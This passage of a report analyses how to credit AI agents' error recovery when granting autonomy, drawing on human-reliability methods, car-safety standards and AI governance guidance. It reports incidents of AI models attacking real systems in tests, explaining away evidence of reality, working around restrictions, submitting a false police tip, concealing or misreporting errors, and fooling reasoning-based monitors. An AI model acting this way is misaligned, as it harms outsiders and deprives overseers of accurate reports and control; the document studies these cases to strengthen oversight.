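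This account comes from one of the parties, but a hypothetical example can show the technical problem it describes. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a database once in 10,000 tasks, and backups fail to restore 1% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the company loses its data once in a million tasks. If the request that deletes the database also deletes the backups, which is complete dependence in THERP's terms, the company loses its data once in 10,000 tasks, as if it had no backups.

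Another copy stored elsewhere, or a hosting company rule that kept deleted volumes for a few days, could still have made the data recoverable. Without either, the deletion was irreversible as soon as the request went through, and nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds.

In both cases, an agent deleted a production database, and the outcome depended on what the surrounding system kept. A company that wants to treat deletions as restorable should therefore keep at least one backup that the agent's credentials can't delete. It should also have someone restore that backup from time to time and record how long this takes and how much recent data is missing.

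## Does good recovery justify more autonomy?

The phone company's agent gets 100 changes a month wrong and corrects 48 of them. Suppose another agent also gets 100 wrong but corrects none. It seems obvious that the company can let the first agent do more without approval. The argument for this has five premises:

1. What matters is the harm that remains after correction, not the number of errors.
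2. An evaluator can measure how often the agent recovers.
3. The agent will recover as often in service as it did in the test.
4. The agent's errors are ones it would want to correct, meaning that it would try to undo the effect once it saw it.
5. Giving credit for recovery won't change how developers and users behave.

The argument that good recovery justifies more autonomy works fairly well for reversible changes the agent made by mistake, if the company has counted the agent's errors in ordinary use. It fails for anything the agent did on purpose, and this flaw in the argument is the hardest to fix with better testing.

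### Harm before the correction

A test that checks a customer's account only at the end of the run can miss harm done before the correction. If the agent cuts off the customer's phone service by mistake and restores it 20 minutes later, the test will record a recovery, even if the customer missed a call from a hospital in the meantime.

Let h₁ be the average harm from an error that the agent corrects, and h₂ the average harm from one it doesn't. Then

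expected harm per change = p × [dc × h₁ + (1 − dc) × h₂]

Suppose a corrected error costs $5 and an uncorrected one costs $50. An agent that makes 100 errors a month and corrects 48 of them causes 48 × $5 + 52 × $50 = $2,840 of harm, compared with $5,000 for an agent that makes as many errors and corrects none. Correcting 48% of errors therefore reduces harm by 43%. If the error is a leak of private data, correcting it may prevent little of the harm, and recovery then reduces total harm very little, however often the agent manages it.

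Some of the harm may also fall on people who don't appear in the company's records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes security tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations outside the test, and an evaluator who scored only the exercise would not have recorded that harm.

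A defender of the argument can reply that h₁ and h₂ should include these harms. That seems right, and the premise then holds as a claim about total harm. But nobody can estimate harm to outsiders very well, so a company might reasonably also limit the raw error rate for actions that affect them.

The number of errors also matters because recovery can fail. Suppose one agent makes 50 errors a month and corrects none, while another makes 500 and corrects 90%. Both leave 50 uncorrected. If a software fault stops agents from reading account settings for a month, the second agent may correct nothing and leave 500. If this happens one month in twenty, the second agent leaves an average of 72.5 errors a month, compared with 50 for the first, so the company should prefer the first agent.

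### How many errors a test needs

Published recovery rates vary enormously, but the company can measure its own agent's rate precisely enough for many decisions. If the agent corrects 48 of 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 58%, so at 100 errors a month the company should expect between 42 and 62 to go uncorrected.

Recovery from rare errors is harder to measure because a test produces few of them. Suppose the agent wrongly cancels five contracts during a test and reinstates all five. An agent that recovers only 55% of the time would do this in about one test in 20, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. By the same standard, an evaluator needs 29 successes in a row to support a claim that the agent recovers at least 90% of the time, and 299 to support a claim of 99%. Rerunning one saved error 29 times isn't enough, because it shows only how reliably the agent corrects that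 error.

The mix of errors in the test also has to match the mix in service. Dokme and colleagues deliberately balanced the kinds of error in their benchmark, and they caution that it doesn't show how often agents make each kind. Suppose an agent corrects 80% of wrong price plans and 20% of wrong lines. A test with equal numbers of each gives a recovery rate of 50%. If nine in ten of the agent's real errors involve the wrong line, the rate in service is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. The premise therefore holds for common errors if the evaluator reweights the results to match the mix in service.

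### From the test to service

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. A setup error had given the exercises internet access they should not have had. Nothing in Anthropic's tests before release had indicated behaviour this serious. None of its security exercises had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was simulated or real. Anthropic has since added one that does, and expects other gaps remain.

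A single good outcome in deployment is weak evidence of how often an agent will repeat it. One model in these incidents stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. From that log alone, an evaluator might have given the model credit for catching its own error. But when Anthropic reran the model from different points in the log, it continued the attack in most reruns. Stopping was also not a full recovery, because it didn't undo the intrusion.

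A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic simulated the most serious incident and found that Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved this way about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their environment was a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why newer models behaved better, which could be due to improved training or awareness of the evaluation.

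Recognising a test could raise or lower an agent's measured recovery rate. The agent might take more care because someone is grading it, or less because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Suppose the phone company's agent recognises 60% of test cases and corrects 70% of its errors in those cases and 30% in the rest. The test gives a recovery rate of 54%, but the rate in service is 30%, so the company finds 70 uncorrected errors a month instead of the expected 46.

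The best reply is to measure recovery on the job. The company can let the agent make easily reversed changes and have a clerk check every changed account at the end of the day, counting the errors the agent fixed and those it left. After a few months, the company has to assume only that next month will resemble the last few, rather than that a test resembles the job. This evidence covers only the kinds of request the agent has handled, and the company has to collect it again when it changes the model.

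### Mistakes and intended actions

EPRI's method gives no credit for self-review when staff commit a deliberate violation. The same rule should apply when an agent reviews its own work and finds the result it intended.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data without the required token or fee, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

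Self-review would not help much with persistence. An agent that finds a way past a paywall has already noticed the restriction, and when it checks its work it will find the task complete. Its d and c for ordinary mistakes could both be excellent without making this behaviour less likely.

The police tip is a less clear case. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. Screening on the receiving end prevented any harm to the investigation, so neither the agent nor its developer earns recovery credit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model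 Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Bot Mutiny also quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude's instructions barred logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". So Claude may have broken no explicit rule, although it made up a witness statement. An evaluator who looked only for broken rules might call this an innocent mistake. When deciding whether to give credit for recovery, it is more useful to ask whether Claude would have withdrawn the tip after seeing what it had sent. There is little reason to think it would have, since sending a tip was the task it had set itself.

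Evaluators can test whether clearer evidence would have changed an agent's behaviour by rerunning parts of the record with added clues. In the security incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its behaviour therefore looks largely like a mistake, and the right cue could have prompted it to stop. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

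Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. It is hard to tell whether such an agent is mistaken or acting on purpose. When crediting recovery, an evaluator should treat the action as intended, because the agent explains away the cues that should prompt it to correct itself.

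The phone company could run a similar experiment. Suppose its fraud team locks some accounts, and the agent sometimes gets around the lock to finish a customer's request. The company can restore one of these accounts and run the request 20 times with a plain explanation of why the lock is there and 20 times without one. If the explanation stops the agent, the agent had probably misunderstood the lock. If it doesn't, the company should count the action as intended.

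The formula then needs two parts. Let p₁ be the rate of mistakes, p₂ the rate of intended wrong actions, and b the share of intended ones that something other than the agent catches and reverses in time:

residual error rate = p₁(1 − dc) + p₂(1 − b)

If 90 of the agent's 100 wrong changes are mistakes, 10 are intended and b is zero, the agent leaves 90 × 0.52 + 10 ≈ 57 instead of 52. The difference is small, but it grows as the agent improves. Suppose a later version makes only 20 mistakes, corrects 18 of them and still bypasses 10 locks. It leaves 2 + 10 = 12 wrong changes out of 30, most of them intended, so its recovery factor R is 10 for mistakes but only 2.5 overall.

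Rewarding recovery could even encourage agents to bypass restrictions deliberately. When a tool refuses a request, an agent that tries another route may be recovering from a fault or evading a rule, and a test that scores only task completion will reward both. Dokme and colleagues avoid part of this problem in customer service by counting a recovery as complete only if every change the agent made complied with the company's policy.

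The best defence of the premise is that serious intended violations seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe as the four, and it considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The search doesn't establish a rate, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. The milder workarounds in the October report also came partly from internal use. Still, a company can reasonably credit recovery from mistakes if it counts intended actions separately and gives the agent no credit for reviewing those actions itself.

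### Errors the agent doesn't report

An agent that conceals an error also takes away other people's chance to correct it. The phone company's agent notices 60 of its 100 errors and corrects 48, which leaves 12 that it knows about and 40 that it missed. Suppose it reports the 12, and a clerk fixes 10 of them and catches 8 of the 40 in a routine review. Then 34 errors remain. If the agent instead reports that every request went through and that it has checked the accounts, the clerk may fix none of them, and all 52 remain.

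Concealing errors also inflates the measured recovery rate. If the company counts errors from the agent's own reports, it will see 48 errors, all corrected, and calculate a recovery rate of 100%.

An agent can also leave a problem out of its report. Suppose it can't open a customer's contract, guesses the price plan and reports only that the change went through. The clerk never learns that the plan was a guess. An evaluator should measure disclosure separately from conduct, because an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. In the four security incidents, for example, Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, even though those actions were harmful.

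An agent can falsely report success without lying. In an experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, more than a third of the runs that agents declared finished had a wrong value in the plan, and the agents may well have believed that it was right. Pakhomov and colleagues also cite separate work on agents that falsely claim success even when nobody has tampered with their history. Other cases look more deliberate. Case studies published by Anthropic include one agent that altered records, another that hid a code change and another that mislabelled a transcript. In all of these cases the clerk has no reason to open the account, so outside recovery is lost whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

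The evaluator replies that the phone company can check the agent's disclosure instead of relying on it. The company can have its own systems list every change the agent made, then compare that list with what the agent told the customer. It should give extra credit for the clerk's corrections only in proportion to how often the agent actually reports its unresolved errors.

### Safeguards that have had nothing to catch

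When an agent intended the action, any credit has to come from permissions, monitors and people. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This is a strong form of dependence, since the reasoning behind the harmful action would also have made the check fail. A company should therefore be wary of crediting any monitor that relies on the agent's explanation of what it did.

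Safeguards may also contribute little to a clean safety record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developer's intentions, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report.

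The review's reasoning about catastrophic harm also applies to ordinary recovery credit. Suppose the phone company's agent has never got around a fraud lock because it isn't capable enough. The monitor that looks for such attempts has had none to catch, so the company knows nothing about b. If the company takes the clean record as proof that b is 1, it will expect a more capable model to leave no wrong changes in place. But if that model gets around 10 locks a month and b is 0.3, seven wrong changes a month will remain.

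A company should give safeguards credit only for attempts they have faced. If the agent makes none, the company can plant some. It may still rely on the agent's limited capability when deciding what this agent can do today, but it can't carry that reason over to the next model. The type of safeguard also matters. Anthropic's report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which makes sense because a monitor that flags an action afterward can help only if somebody can still undo the action.

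### What developers and users do with the credit

If a company rewards a high recovery rate, a developer can raise it without making the agent safer. Suppose training leads the agent to make 100 extra trivial slips a month, such as opening the wrong account page, and to correct each one immediately. It now corrects 148 of 200 errors, so its recovery rate rises from 48% to 74%, but it still leaves 52 errors uncorrected. The company can remove this incentive by basing autonomy on the residual error rate instead.

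Training directly on the test is harder to prevent. The agent may learn to correct the errors in the test but fail to correct similar ones after deployment. Anthropic warns that reward hacking, where a model exploits how a training task is scored instead of doing what the task was meant to teach, becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

Customers should want agents that are trained to recover from errors, provided that the skill carries over to new errors. An evaluator can check this by testing the agent on errors the developer has never seen. Anthropic used a held-out test like this to measure biased reasoning and found the lowest rates in its newest models. More alignment training also reduced the rate, which is some evidence that the improvement is real.

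Users may respond to good recovery by checking less. Suppose a clerk reviews every change and catches half of the 52 errors the agent leaves, so 26 remain. If the company then credits the agent for recovery and has the clerk review only one change in five, the clerk catches about 5 errors and 47 remain, although the agent is no worse than before. Even without a new policy, the clerk may start to approve changes without opening the accounts, like the THERP supervisor who seldom checks dependable staff.

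The company might also give the agent more work. If it doubles the volume to 20,000 changes a month, the agent makes 200 errors and leaves 104 uncorrected, more than the 100 that an agent that couldn't recover from errors would have left at the original volume.

Taken literally, the premise that behaviour won't change is false, because the purpose of granting autonomy is to reduce checking. The argument can still hold if the evaluator calculates the residual error rate for the new arrangement, using the review that will actually take place and the number of changes the agent will make. After granting autonomy, the company should also keep having someone fully check a random sample of accounts, so that it can find out whether the estimate was right and restore the old level of review if it wasn't.

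## Autonomy levels and who is relied on to catch errors

Giving an agent more autonomy changes who has to catch its errors. If a clerk approves every change, the clerk can stop a wrong one before it happens. If nobody approves changes, the company relies on the agent to notice its own errors, or on someone else to find them later. The evaluator has to know who is relied on at each level before choosing values for d and c, because those values will be very different for a clerk and an agent.

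### What each level assumes

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels by the role of the agent's user. It treats the level as a design choice, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before every action. The levels are based on what the user can do, not on who repairs errors, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from the user's controls.

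| User's role | What the user can do | Who has to catch an error | Time left to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Runs the work and calls on the agent for help | The user | No limit beforehand, because the agent waits |
| 2. Collaborator | Edits the plan, sees the agent's work and can take it over | The user | Whatever remains when the user next looks |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and asks it to redo steps | The user notices, the agent corrects | Whatever remains at the next consultation |
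| 4. Approver | Approves consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | The user for actions that need approval, the agent for the rest | No limit before an approved action; otherwise the action's own time window |
| 5. Observer | Reads the logs and can shut the agent down | The agent | The action's own time window |

Suppose the phone company's agent chooses the wrong line for roaming an hour before the customer lands. At level 1, the clerk sees the line number before anything changes, so catching the error counts as prevention, not recovery. At level 2, a clerk who checks the shared work every 20 minutes will have at least 40 minutes left to correct the account directly.

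At Level 3, d depends on the clerk and c on the agent. If the agent next consults the clerk after 50 minutes, the clerk has 10 minutes to spot and explain the problem, and the agent then has to fix it. This is a poor arrangement for most of the models that Dokme and colleagues tested, which rarely corrected an error even after someone had pointed to the exact action.

Level 4 combines two arrangements. The clerk can stop a wrong change that needs approval, but the company relies on the agent alone to catch errors in every other change. If the agent decides which changes need approval, the same misunderstanding can cause an error and keep the agent from requesting approval, because an agent that is sure it has the right line has no reason to ask. Feng and colleagues list knowing when to seek approval as an open problem.

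At level 5, the user's only control is an emergency off-switch. Using it can prevent further errors but can't undo earlier ones, and may cause a new one. If the clerk stops the agent after it removes the old price plan but before it adds the new one, the customer has no plan. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, where the agent can't affect the outside world, and for work so complex that a user would introduce errors.

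Feng and colleagues' definition of "user" includes AI agents. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that passes final approval to a separate reviewer agent. Such a system could qualify as level 4 without human approval. An evaluator who assumed a person gave the approval would overlook the dependence between the coding agent's errors and the reviewer's.

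### How current rules treat reversibility

Recent guidance on agents often mentions whether an action can be undone, but seldom gives a number or a test.

The non-profit Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that follow an agent as it works and either stop it or alert a person when something looks wrong. This adds another party that could catch errors, although the monitoring can cost about as much as the agent. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes, how reversible its actions are and what its design lets it do. The paper's summary gives examples of each factor but no thresholds. It classes financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, which is a sensible warning but too coarse for calculating credit for error recovery, because a company can refund some payments completely and restore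 some deleted records from a backup.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state, which would rule out leaving a customer halfway between two price plans. But the legal power to reverse an output does not help if the company has already acted on it by giving away a phone number.

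Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't specify how many errors the overseer must catch or how quickly. It sets a minimum number of checkers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum work. The article doesn't specify how well these people must perform or how independent their errors must be.

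The phone company's agent may not count as high-risk, and companies with high-risk systems have more time to prepare. National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including systems used in employment and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Singapore's guidance is more detailed. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats reversibility as one factor in how much harm an error can do. An agent can easily rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time, but it can't take back an email to people outside the company. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments, messages and permanent deletions. It prefers controls in the surrounding system to instructions in the agent's prompt. Such controls wouldn't rely on the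 agent to know when to ask. If no supervisor is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

IMDA also suggests monitoring how often the people who approve actions reject or modify them, and how long they take to decide. Few rejections or very quick decisions may mean they are approving actions without checking them. These measurements are useful, but IMDA doesn't say what rate or time should cause concern.

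AI companies have started to put similar rules into their products. Anthropic describes an automatic mode in which a classifier allows or blocks actions its coding agent is about to take. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The classifier is designed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion was destructive and irreversible. The rule considers both what the user authorised and whether the action can be undone, but it relies on a model's judgment rather than a numerical threshold.

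Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports that the classifier in its similar system blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The classifier reviews only actions that aren't on an approved list or confined to a closed environment. When it blocks an action, the agent receives an explanation and can often find a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of conversations include an interruption for the user. These figures show how much the system disturbs people, but not how many harmful actions it lets through.

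### Grading a hazard by how many drivers could avert it

Car-safety engineers quantify the human contribution. Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, they rate each hazard for severity, for how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and for controllability. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's definition of controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". The three ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are, from A to D. The last column of the table applies to a hazard that could kill someone and that arises in everyday driving.

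| Class | Description | Drivers who could avoid the harm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% | D |

Controllability therefore works like recovery credit, since a hazard that more drivers can avert needs less protection from the vehicle. But the credit comes in large steps, and there is none below 90%. The phone company's agent, which recovers from 48% of its errors, would be in C3 and get no credit, as would the nuclear crews in Kim and colleagues' study, who corrected about a third of their errors. A threshold of 90% makes sense for fatal crashes but is probably too strict for wrong phone bills. The requirement to state what share of people could prevent the harm in time is still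 useful for agents.

Engineers can test that share. A common test for C2 exposes at least 20 ordinary drivers to the hazard and requires all of them to cope. This is slightly lenient, because 20 successes in a row support a rate of only about 86% by the standard under which 29 support 90%.

Drivers supervising a partly automated car may do far worse than a designer expects. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) describes a simulator experiment with 32 drivers. When the steering system reached its limits in a bend, none of them managed to stay out of the oncoming lane. Getting their hands back on the wheel added to their reaction time. When the car braked for no reason, only 7 of the 32 (22%) overrode it with the accelerator, although half of the drivers had received the kind of information a car manual gives. These results would put both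 hazards in C3. The phone company's clerk has more time than a driver in a bend, but the experiment shows why an evaluator should measure a supervisor's performance instead of assuming it.

A driverless car has no driver to react to a fault. The cautious choice is to rate every hazard C3, which gives the car no credit for any backup system. Shinde and colleagues propose measuring the backup system instead. They define "transferability" as the car's ability to hand control to a fallback system and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm. Anyone claiming credit must state the driving conditions, the type of fault, the time limit, the number of trials and the success rate. The rating depends on the lower end of the confidence interval, not the average. Under that rule, the phone company's agent, with 48 corrections in 100 errors, would get credit for correcting about 38% of its errors.

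Shinde and colleagues also compare what a fallback is designed to do with what it can achieve on the road. A car that is meant to pull onto the hard shoulder can't do so if the shoulder is blocked. Similarly, the phone company's undo function might work on an ordinary day but fail on the night when the billing system locks every account. The researchers propose four classes, T0 to T3, but leave the numerical boundaries to be set for each type of vehicle and setting. Their proposal isn't part of the standard, but it suits a level 5 agent well, since that agent also has no driver.

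### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides rare data on how people use agents once they have them. It analyses 998,481 actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, along with sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A Claude model classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data.

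Only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible, but a single task can involve many actions. If a task takes 100 actions and irreversible ones occur at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many tasks would have none and some would have several. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and an agent that handles payments or customer messages would have a much larger share of irreversible actions.

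A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because the model sometimes identified involvement where there was none. Involvement fell as the work got harder, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that difficult tasks get the most supervision. One likely reason for the drop is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

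People also supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent from when it starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. On the five-level scale, these users moved from approver towards collaborator or observer while the product stayed the same.

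Moving from approving each command to watching the agent matters for recovery credit because it replaces prevention with recovery. A user who approves each command can stop a deletion before it happens, while one who watches can interrupt only after seeing something wrong. That works for a file edit but not for a deletion that takes effect immediately. Anthropic acknowledges that software suits this kind of supervision unusually well, because users can test and compare the results before releasing them.

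Users can also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and other users had enough to continue by themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns (0.32 × 9%). These figures don't measure how many errors they missed.

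Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Asking can prevent errors caused by a vague request, but it won't help much when the agent is confidently wrong.

Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a 93% approval rate when discussing Anthropic's automatic mode. Whether that is too high depends on how many requests people should have rejected. At the phone company, 1% of changes are wrong, so a perfect clerk would approve 99%. A clerk who rejected 100 changes at random would also approve 99%, but would catch only about one of the 100 errors. IMDA's rejection rate would be the same for both clerks, although the time they take might differ.

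The company can find out by adding known errors to the approval queue. Suppose it adds 50 wrong changes over a month, with safeguards to keep them from taking effect, and the clerk rejects 30. The clerk's catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 73%. The added errors should resemble the agent's real ones and be few enough that the clerk doesn't start looking harder. The company also needs to keep the queue at its normal length, since a clerk who catches 60% of errors among 50 requests a day may catch far fewer among 500.

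Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. It recommends asking instead whether people can monitor the agent and step in. The objection to blanket approval is reasonable, but Anthropic sells agents and its evidence comes mostly from programmers. When an action is irreversible, people have to be able to step in before the agent takes it, which comes close to requiring approval.

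### Setting a level for each class of action

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue each agent a certificate stating the highest autonomy level at which it may operate. The certificate would apply to a particular model, set of tools and working environment. The developer would have to renew it if any of these changed, so companies would be less likely to rely on an outdated assessment. But a single level covers everything the agent does, from turning roaming off to giving up a phone number.

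Suppose 100 of the phone company's 10,000 monthly changes release a number and the other 9,900 are easy to reverse. If the company requires approval for every change and each approval takes a minute, clerks spend about 167 hours a month on approvals, mostly for changes that hardly need them. If the company requires no approval, it relies on the agent to catch errors that the agent can't undo. If it requires approval only for number releases, a clerk can spend ten minutes on each one, including a call to the customer, and the work takes about 17 hours a month.

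A level 4 certificate could describe this arrangement or one where the clerk approves refunds and the agent releases numbers without asking. So the evaluator also needs the list of actions that require approval.

Feng and colleagues' suggested test for assigning a level has the same weakness. An agent first attempts tasks alone and counts as level 5 if its success rate passes a threshold. If it fails, a user provides more and more help until it passes. With a threshold of 95%, an agent could qualify for level 5 even if it destroys data in the tasks it fails. Measuring task success also misses errors that remain after the agent has finished. The test may show how much help an agent needs to do its job, but not how much supervision it needs to do that job safely.

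Some companies already set autonomy levels by type of task. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, scored every type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who is relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The employee who made the request confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer later audits a sample |
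| 30% | Corrections to data mappings, failed connections | An engineer approves the agent's proposed fix |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | People do the work without the agent |

This is close to a real test, because the scores determine who has to act. It still depends on classifying requests correctly, and the classification of the access requests in the first row is questionable. Dayos treats them as fully reversible because it can withdraw access later. But if the agent gives an employee access to the wrong files, the employee may read them before the next audit, and withdrawing access won't undo that. The employee may also have little reason to object to having too much access, so an evaluator should give their confirmation less credit than one from someone the error would harm.

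How long an approval lasts also affects how much of an agent's work the user checks. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can read files without approval. According to IMDA, approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can last permanently for that project or command. If a user approves a command once and the agent runs it 1,000 times, the user has checked one use and the company relies on something else to catch errors in the other 999. CodeBuddy reduces this risk by asking for approval again if a command looks suspicious, for example because the agent has added a second instruction to the end of it.

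The first difficulty with setting levels by class is sorting the actions. A function's name is often not enough, because the same function can delete a test account, which is harmless, or a customer's account, which isn't. A classifier can use the context, but its decisions may vary between runs on the same case. Cursor ran its classifier repeatedly on the same cases to find inconsistent results, then adjusted it. A misclassified action gets the wrong supervisor, so the company has to count sorting errors as well as the agent's own.

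Harm can also come from a combination of actions that each seem safe. The phone company might let the agent change a customer's email address without approval, since it can change the address back, and might also let it email a copy of a bill. If the agent enters the wrong address and then sends the bill, it has disclosed the customer's call records to a stranger. The company could require approval for any email to an address that changed in the past day, but someone has to anticipate the problem first. The agent may also be able to reach a restricted result through an action that doesn't need approval. If releasing a number needs approval but closing a line doesn't, and closing a line releases its number, the agent can give up the number without approval and without meaning to evade the rule.

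Smaller classes also provide less evidence. If the agent makes 100 contract changes a month and gets 1% wrong, the company will see about one error a month. Even if the agent corrects every error, the company will need nearly two and a half years to see the 29 corrections that support a recovery rate of 90%. The company could combine similar classes, but it would have to show that the agent recovers equally well from errors in each. Otherwise it should keep a small class at a low level of autonomy, or create test errors in copies of real accounts.

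People may also lose track of who is responsible for what. A clerk who approves number releases might assume that the fraud team approves contract changes, while the fraud team assumes the clerk does. This confusion is less likely when the whole agent has one autonomy level. The company can reduce it by naming one person or system for each class and checking that they receive the cases.

Slow approval can do harm. If a customer reports a stolen phone at 2 a.m. and no clerk is on duty, waiting until morning gives the thief hours to run up charges. Blocking the phone is easy to reverse, so the agent should probably do it at once and let a clerk review it later. Releasing the customer's number can wait for a clerk's approval, so a single autonomy level for the whole agent would be wrong for one of these two actions.

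## A worked assessment of one agent

This section works through a full calculation for the phone company's agent to show how the rules fit together. All the figures are invented, and the procedure is a proposal based on the rules of HRA, not an established method for AI agents. The steps are to count the errors, give credit for recovery, allow for dependence and then vary the inputs. Xing and colleagues similarly end their eight-step process with analyses of uncertainty, sensitivity and dependence.

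The agent makes 10,000 changes a month and gets 1% of each class wrong. A change counts as irreversible if the company can reduce its harm but not fully undo it.

| Class | Example | Changes | Errors | Cost of each uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Turning roaming on | 9,000 | 90 | 1 unit |
| Compensable | Charging a fee | 900 | 9 | 20 units |
| Irreversible | Releasing a number | 100 | 1 | 1,000 units |

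If nobody corrected anything, the errors would cost 90 + 180 + 1,000 = 1,270 units a month. The company will accept an average of 700.

### One credit for everything, or credit by class

Suppose the agent corrects about half of its errors in tests. A careful evaluator gives 50% credit only to restorable changes, where the agent has a way to undo the change, a sign that it needs undoing, something monitoring for that sign, and enough time to act. Compensable changes get 20%, because few refunds fully make up for the customer's loss, and irreversible changes get nothing. A less careful evaluator gives every class 50%.

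| Class | Errors left, 50% for all | Loss | Errors left, credit by class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Compensable | 4.5 | 90 | 7.2 | 144 |
| Irreversible | 0.5 | 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total | 50 | 635 | 53.2 | 1,189 |

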